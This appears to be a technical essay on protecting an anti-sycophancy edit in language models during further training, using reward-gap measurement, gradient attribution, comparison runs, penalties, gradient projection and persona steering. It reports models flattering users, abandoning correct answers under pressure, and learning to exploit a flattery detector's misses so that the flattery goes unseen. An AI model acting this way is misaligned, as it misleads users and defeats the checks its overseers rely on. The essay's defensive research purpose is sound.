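The drift stops being reversible if the developer later trains on the logged conversations. Suppose an edited model flatters 0.1% of the time with an empty memory, so training rarely samples flattery to reinforce. If users' memories add 4 to the log-odds, flattery rises to about 5% and appears in about a third of groups of eight replies. Memory would then supply the examples that training needs to undo the edit. If the developer also removes the memories from the prompts before training, the model learns to flatter without them, and clearing the memory no longer reverses the drift.

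## Measuring the direction and changing it

Before training an edited model further, a developer can estimate which way the reward will push the edited behaviour. During training, comparison runs can show whether any weakening of the edit comes from the reward or from general drift. If the reward pushes against the edit, the developer can change the reward, the training steps or the state of the model while it trains.

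### The reward gap before release

The easiest measurement is the reward gap. The developer collects prompts that invite the edited behaviour, such as messages containing a false claim, and has the edited model respond to each one many times. They score the responses with the reward that training will use after release, and calculate the gap for each type of prompt.

A successful edit makes flattering responses rare. Collecting 64 for one prompt takes about 1,280 samples if the model flatters 5% of the time, and 64,000 if it flatters 0.1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by instructing models to agree with the user or correct them. But when asking for agreement, they also told the model to justify the user's answer and never admit that it could be wrong. An edited model that still flatters occasionally may agree more hesitantly, and hesitant agreement may receive a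 different reward. A developer can check for this by comparing the instructed responses with a few dozen spontaneous ones gathered across many prompts.

Even 128 responses give only a rough figure for a single prompt. If rewards vary within each group with a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard error of about 0.18, so a true gap of 0.2 could appear negative. Averaging over 100 prompts of the same type reduces the error to about 0.02. Sampling can also miss rare, very high rewards, which can reverse the direction under strong optimisation. If one flattering response in a hundred earns such a reward, a sample of 64 flattering responses has a 53% chance of containing none.

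Each type of prompt should be narrow enough that opposite gaps within it don't cancel out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test set of 3,298 prompts that vary in subject, stakes, the kind of pressure on the model and how open the user seems to disagreement. In the human preference data they studied, raters favoured agreement more when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The labels for pressure are less reliable. Two automated judges both detected the intended kind of pressure in 75.7% of a sample of prompts, but agreed that it was the main kind in only 23.3%.

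Sorting the responses also introduces errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader matched expert judgments on 92.9% of held-out examples. If a grader mislabels 7% of flattering responses and 7% of honest ones, a model that flatters 5% of the time will appear to flatter 11.3% of the time, and a doubling to 10% will look like a rise to 15.6%. At the lower rate, more than half of the responses labeled flattering would be honest, which would also shrink the measured gap.

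If the reward consists of live ratings, the developer can't use it to score stored responses, so they need either a reward model fitted to earlier ratings or a small trial in which users rate both kinds of response to their own prompts.

The largest blind spot is training data in which the behaviour never comes up. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. For half the data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the trained model apparently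 learned this tendency from the contrast between their responses on other topics.

A developer would have found nothing by reading the data or by measuring the gap only on the data's prompts. The behaviour of the two Qwen models was more informative. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. It is therefore worth testing the models that wrote the responses if a product retrains on preference pairs.

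### Comparing the two gradients

The inner product of the two gradients can detect effects that come through shared weights. If g is 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other, and p is the current rate of flattery, the gradient of that rate is the average over sampled responses y of

(g(y) − p) ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y. A step in this direction makes flattering responses more likely and the rest less likely. The developer also needs the step that the optimiser would take on a batch of ordinary deployment traffic, since the optimiser's rescaling can reverse the sign. If the inner product of the two is positive, the step will increase flattery.

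*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons mislead. Nautiyal used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to answer a nonsense word with a code word, and rewarded the code word only in certain early samples. Because the cause was known, Nautiyal could test whether gradients identified it. The gradients picked out the responsible samples more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradient, with no reference to the behaviour, worked about as well, because the gradients had mostly revealed which steps changed the model at all.

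The direction also depended on where the code word appeared. Nautiyal computed the gradient for the code word from the model's real responses. In three training runs, the cosine similarity between this gradient and a reference computed the same way was between 0.11 and 0.30. When the reference instead came from an artificial reply that began with the code word, the similarity was between −0.11 and zero. For an edit against sycophancy, this is a reason to use flattery from the model's own responses rather than a stock phrase such as "You're right".

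In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients can identify the data responsible for a change in behaviour. They took two models, one Qwen and one Mistral, that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and collected harmful answers that each gave to questions unrelated to code. They then ranked 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example ranks above a random secure one, was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model. Guessing would score 0.5.

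The difference between an AUC of 0.865 and one of 0.604 is large in practice. Suppose a small fraction of a dataset is responsible for a behaviour, and the similarity scores of responsible and harmless examples follow bell curves of equal width. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest similarity scores would then remove about 76% of the responsible ones at the higher AUC, but only 32% at the lower.

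With gradients from the same models before the insecure-code training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so a measurement made in advance would have been almost useless. The first training step predicted misaligned preferences well in the earlier study, but the task there was to predict which test prompts would change most. Reddy and colleagues tried to identify which examples caused the change, and an early gradient may be worse at that.

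The developer should therefore repeat the measurement as training proceeds. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traces the influence of data in online reinforcement learning separately for each round of data collection and training. The gradients should also come from the model in question. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning the secure examples usually ranked higher.

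Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only in the last four blocks of layers, which let them process 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public training set, in about an hour on eight processors. This shortcut would miss the edited weights if an edit were in an early layer. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of one kind of attack fell from 47.7% to 37% on a Qwen model and by 7 to 8 points on the other two. Removing 40% gave no benefit on the one model they tested, probably because it also removed examples that supported refusals.

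They did not test sycophancy, where filtering may work less well. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that another attribution method had linked to sycophancy, with little effect. They think this is because the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

### Checkpoints and comparison runs

The inner product predicts only the effect of a small step, so the developer also has to measure the behaviour, using the same test prompts at every checkpoint. Blank and colleagues' test, a useful example, contains 1,000 questions that every model in the comparison initially answers correctly, each followed by 11 objections of varying force. The model's preference for an agreeing answer over a correction is also worth recording, because it can rise long before the model starts to flatter users noticeably.

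A developer who relies on one benchmark could miss a change in a model or attribute it to the wrong stage of training. Blank and colleagues found that preference training more than doubled sycophancy in OLMo 3. But Yang and colleagues, who applied several benchmarks at each stage of training in open models, found that the preference stage often had little or no effect.

Even a reliable test of the edited model can't show why its behaviour changed. For that, the developer needs two comparison runs, one that gives an unedited model the same training and one that trains the edited model on a reward that favours neither behaviour. Suppose flattery in the edited model rises from 5% to 20%. With invented figures, the two simplest explanations would look like this:

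| Run | Before training | After, if the reward opposes the edit | After, if general drift wears the edit away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model, deployment reward | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Unedited model, deployment reward | 60% | 88% | about 60% |
| Edited model, neutral reward | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The top row is the same in both cases. If the reward favours flattery, the unedited model should also become more sycophantic, while the edited model should keep its low rate of sycophancy under the neutral reward. If the edit is just fragile, it should fade under either reward, while the unedited model has no edit that could fade.

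The increases are comparable in log-odds but not in percentage points. From 5% to 20% and from 60% to 88% are both increases of about 1.56 in log-odds. If flattery under the neutral reward rose to 10%, an increase of 0.75, drift would account for roughly half of the erosion, assuming the two effects add. The unedited model is also an imperfect comparison, because training reinforces a common behaviour more strongly than a rare one. A model that was never very sycophantic and also starts at 5% would be a useful second comparison.

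Giving every response the same reward doesn't work as a neutral reward under GRPO, because the model then learns nothing and can't drift. Random rewards are not reliably neutral. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes reports that random rewards greatly improved the maths scores of some Qwen models but not those of several other model families. Researchers disagree about whether the gains came from memorised test questions or from a bias in how the algorithm limits its updates.

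A better choice is to use the deployment reward but subtract the measured gap from the reward for every flattering response. The model then still learns the rest of its job, so it drifts realistically. The weights should also move about as far as in the main run. Nautiyal points out that the size of a GRPO update depends on how many groups contain responses with different rewards, so two runs with the same number of steps can change a model by different amounts.

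Reversing the reward gap is another good test of what sets the direction of change. Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the data from the two Qwen models. Training on the swapped data lowered the rate of giving in from 12% to 0.6%, while training on the original data raised it to 35%. General drift would not reverse with the labels, so the preference itself must have set the direction.

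Developers should repeat each run with different random seeds. Nautiyal trained the model three times with identical settings, and the planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses. A developer who did only one run of each kind could easily mistake this variation for erosion.

### Penalising agreement

If the comparison runs show that the reward is the problem, the most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false claim and 0 otherwise, and subtract λA from the reward. This multiplies the exponential weight of every agreeing response by e^(−βλ). The earlier formula for the best policy becomes

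log-odds after training = log-odds under the reference + ln(m₁/m₀) − βλ,

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing and honest responses from the reference model. The last two terms cancel when

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀).

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is necessary.

If all agreeing responses earn r₁ and all honest ones earn r₀, then m₁/m₀ is e^(β(r₁ − r₀)), so λ equals the reward gap, r₁ − r₀. For example, if flattery earns 0.3 more than honesty, the penalty is 0.3 at any strength of optimisation. When rewards vary within each group, the average gap can be a badly wrong estimate of the penalty. In the earlier example of rare, delightful flattery, the average gap was −0.9, which suggests that no penalty is needed, but the formula gives a penalty of 4.4 at β = 1.

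Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy the uncorrected reward would have produced. They do not test the penalty in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The penalty holds the behaviour at the reference model's level, so it protects an edit only if the reference is the edited model. If the reference is an unedited model that flatters 60% of the time, the penalty would hold flattery at 60%. The penalty also would not help if the neutral run erodes the edit just as much, because then the reward is not causing the erosion.

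A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds only the average rate of flattery steady. In the earlier case, flattery earns 0.3 more reward than honesty on 35% of prompts and 0.2 less on the rest. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the edited reference flatters 5% of the time on both kinds of prompt. A single agreement penalty of about 0.19 keeps the overall rate at 5%, but flattery still rises to 14% where it earns more than honesty and falls to 0.1% elsewhere. The developer should therefore set the penalty separately for broad types of prompt where the reward gaps differ.

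All of this depends on detecting whether the user's claim is false and whether the response endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier or a probe on the model's activations. They warn that agreement is often implicit, and that the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

Suppose flattery again earns 0.3 more than honesty, the KL penalty has weight 0.1, and the developer subtracts 0.3 from each response the detector flags. The detector never flags an honest response, but it misses the subtlest 20% of flattery. The best policy then flatters 20% of the time instead of 5%, and 83% of its flattery goes undetected. The share of responses the detector flags falls from 4% to 3.4%. A larger penalty would hardly help, since even an unlimited one would leave the true flattery rate at 17.5%. The developer should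 therefore evaluate the model with people or with a different detector from the one used in training.

### Removing the conflicting part of each step

Gradient projection leaves the reward alone and changes the training steps, so it can also help when the damage comes through shared weights. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, used it to protect refusals during fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. At each step, they compute the gradient u for the user's task and the gradient a for a small set of examples of safe behaviour. If their inner product is negative, they replace u with

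u − (⟨u, a⟩/‖a‖²) a,

where ‖a‖² is the squared length of a. This removes the part of u that points against a and leaves the rest. They then add a itself, with an adjustable weight, so each step also trains the model to be safe. For an edit against sycophancy, the examples would be false claims with suitable corrections.

When a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, an unprotected Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful requests. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.2%, and the model classified film reviews, the task it was being trained on, with almost the same accuracy. The method works best when it trains the model to match the original model's full output probabilities and not just its wording. With only ten safety examples, the unsafe rate was 4.6% when the model was trained to match the probabilities and 31.5% when it was trained to match the wording. In Yi and colleagues'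 test, matching the probabilities used nearly twice as much computing capacity as matching the wording, and almost four times as much as unprotected fine-tuning. To protect an edit, the model must again be trained to match the edited version.

SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient at every step, so these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from projection. At a harmful share of 20%, mixing 100 refusals into the training data left 32.7% of answers unsafe, while SafeGrad with the same kind of target left 11.7%, but SafeGrad also trains on the safety examples more often. On harmless data, Yi and colleagues found no conflict on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, so projection would have had little to remove. Zhang and colleagues, who used a related method, found more conflict in maths and code training.

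Projection guarantees only that an infinitely small step does not harm the edit, so a real step can still do some damage because of the curvature that Springer and colleagues describe. The optimiser can also undo the projection more directly. Suppose the task improves in the direction (1, 1) and the edited behaviour in the direction (−2, 1). Their inner product is −1, and projection changes the task direction to (0.6, 1.2), which no longer conflicts with the edit. But AdamW's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so the model still moves along (1, 1) and the conflict returns in full. Adding the safety gradient, as SafeGrad does, would counteract this. A developer could also project the optimiser's finished step instead of the gradient.

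Unlike the agreement penalty, projection doesn't change which behaviour gets rewarded. If users still reward flattery, further learning will start to undo the edit once the developer stops projecting.

### Supplying the trait during training

In preventative steering, researchers first find a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Because the model already shows the trait during training, there is less pressure on the model to learn it.

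Suppose a model's level of flattery is a single number, w + c, where w comes from its weights and starts at 0, and c comes from the added vector. The training data contain flattery at a level of 1. Without steering, training raises w to 1. With c = 1, the model already matches the data, so w stays at 0 and removing the vector after training leaves no flattery. With c = 2, w falls to −1, so once the vector is removed, the model is less flattering than it was before training.

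Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used the method while teaching a Qwen model 1,000 new facts. Without steering, this training made the model more likely to invent things. Steering kept invention at its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was 79% rather than 93%. Subtracting the vector after training, by enough to have the same effect on invention, reduced accuracy to 37%. When they steered during training on harmless medical data, sycophancy fell to about zero. Less sycophancy is welcome, but the drop is consistent with the overshoot in the example, and a similar drop might be a problem for traits that a developer wants to hold at a certain level.

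The method may not transfer well to learning from rewards. When a model imitates flattering text, the push on the log-odds of flattery is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model flatters. Steering that probability from 5% to 95% therefore makes the push 19 times weaker. Under plain policy gradient, the push is proportional to p(1 − p). It is the same at 5% and 95% but over five times larger at 50%, so moderate steering could speed up the erosion of the edit. On-policy training on live ratings would also require the developer to show users the flattering version. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering within GRPO, but for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a behaviour last after training.

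Preventative steering can also change behaviours that it does not target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts), and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. At strength 3, sycophancy still scored between 28% and 76%, compared with at least 89% without steering. Tang and Murillo steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

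Steering against sycophancy also changed how the models responded to harmful requests, but two safety tests disagreed about the direction:

| Model | HarmBench: successful attacks | XSTest: unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect. Successful attacks on the larger Qwen model fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, while hallucination fell only to 70%. Much of the drop in attacks may come from restoring refusals, which the hallucination data had badly weakened before any steering.

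Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. General knowledge and coherence barely changed in any test, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have missed even the largest shifts in refusals. The fixed test prompts should therefore also cover refusals and other behaviours the developer wants to keep, with more than one test for each.
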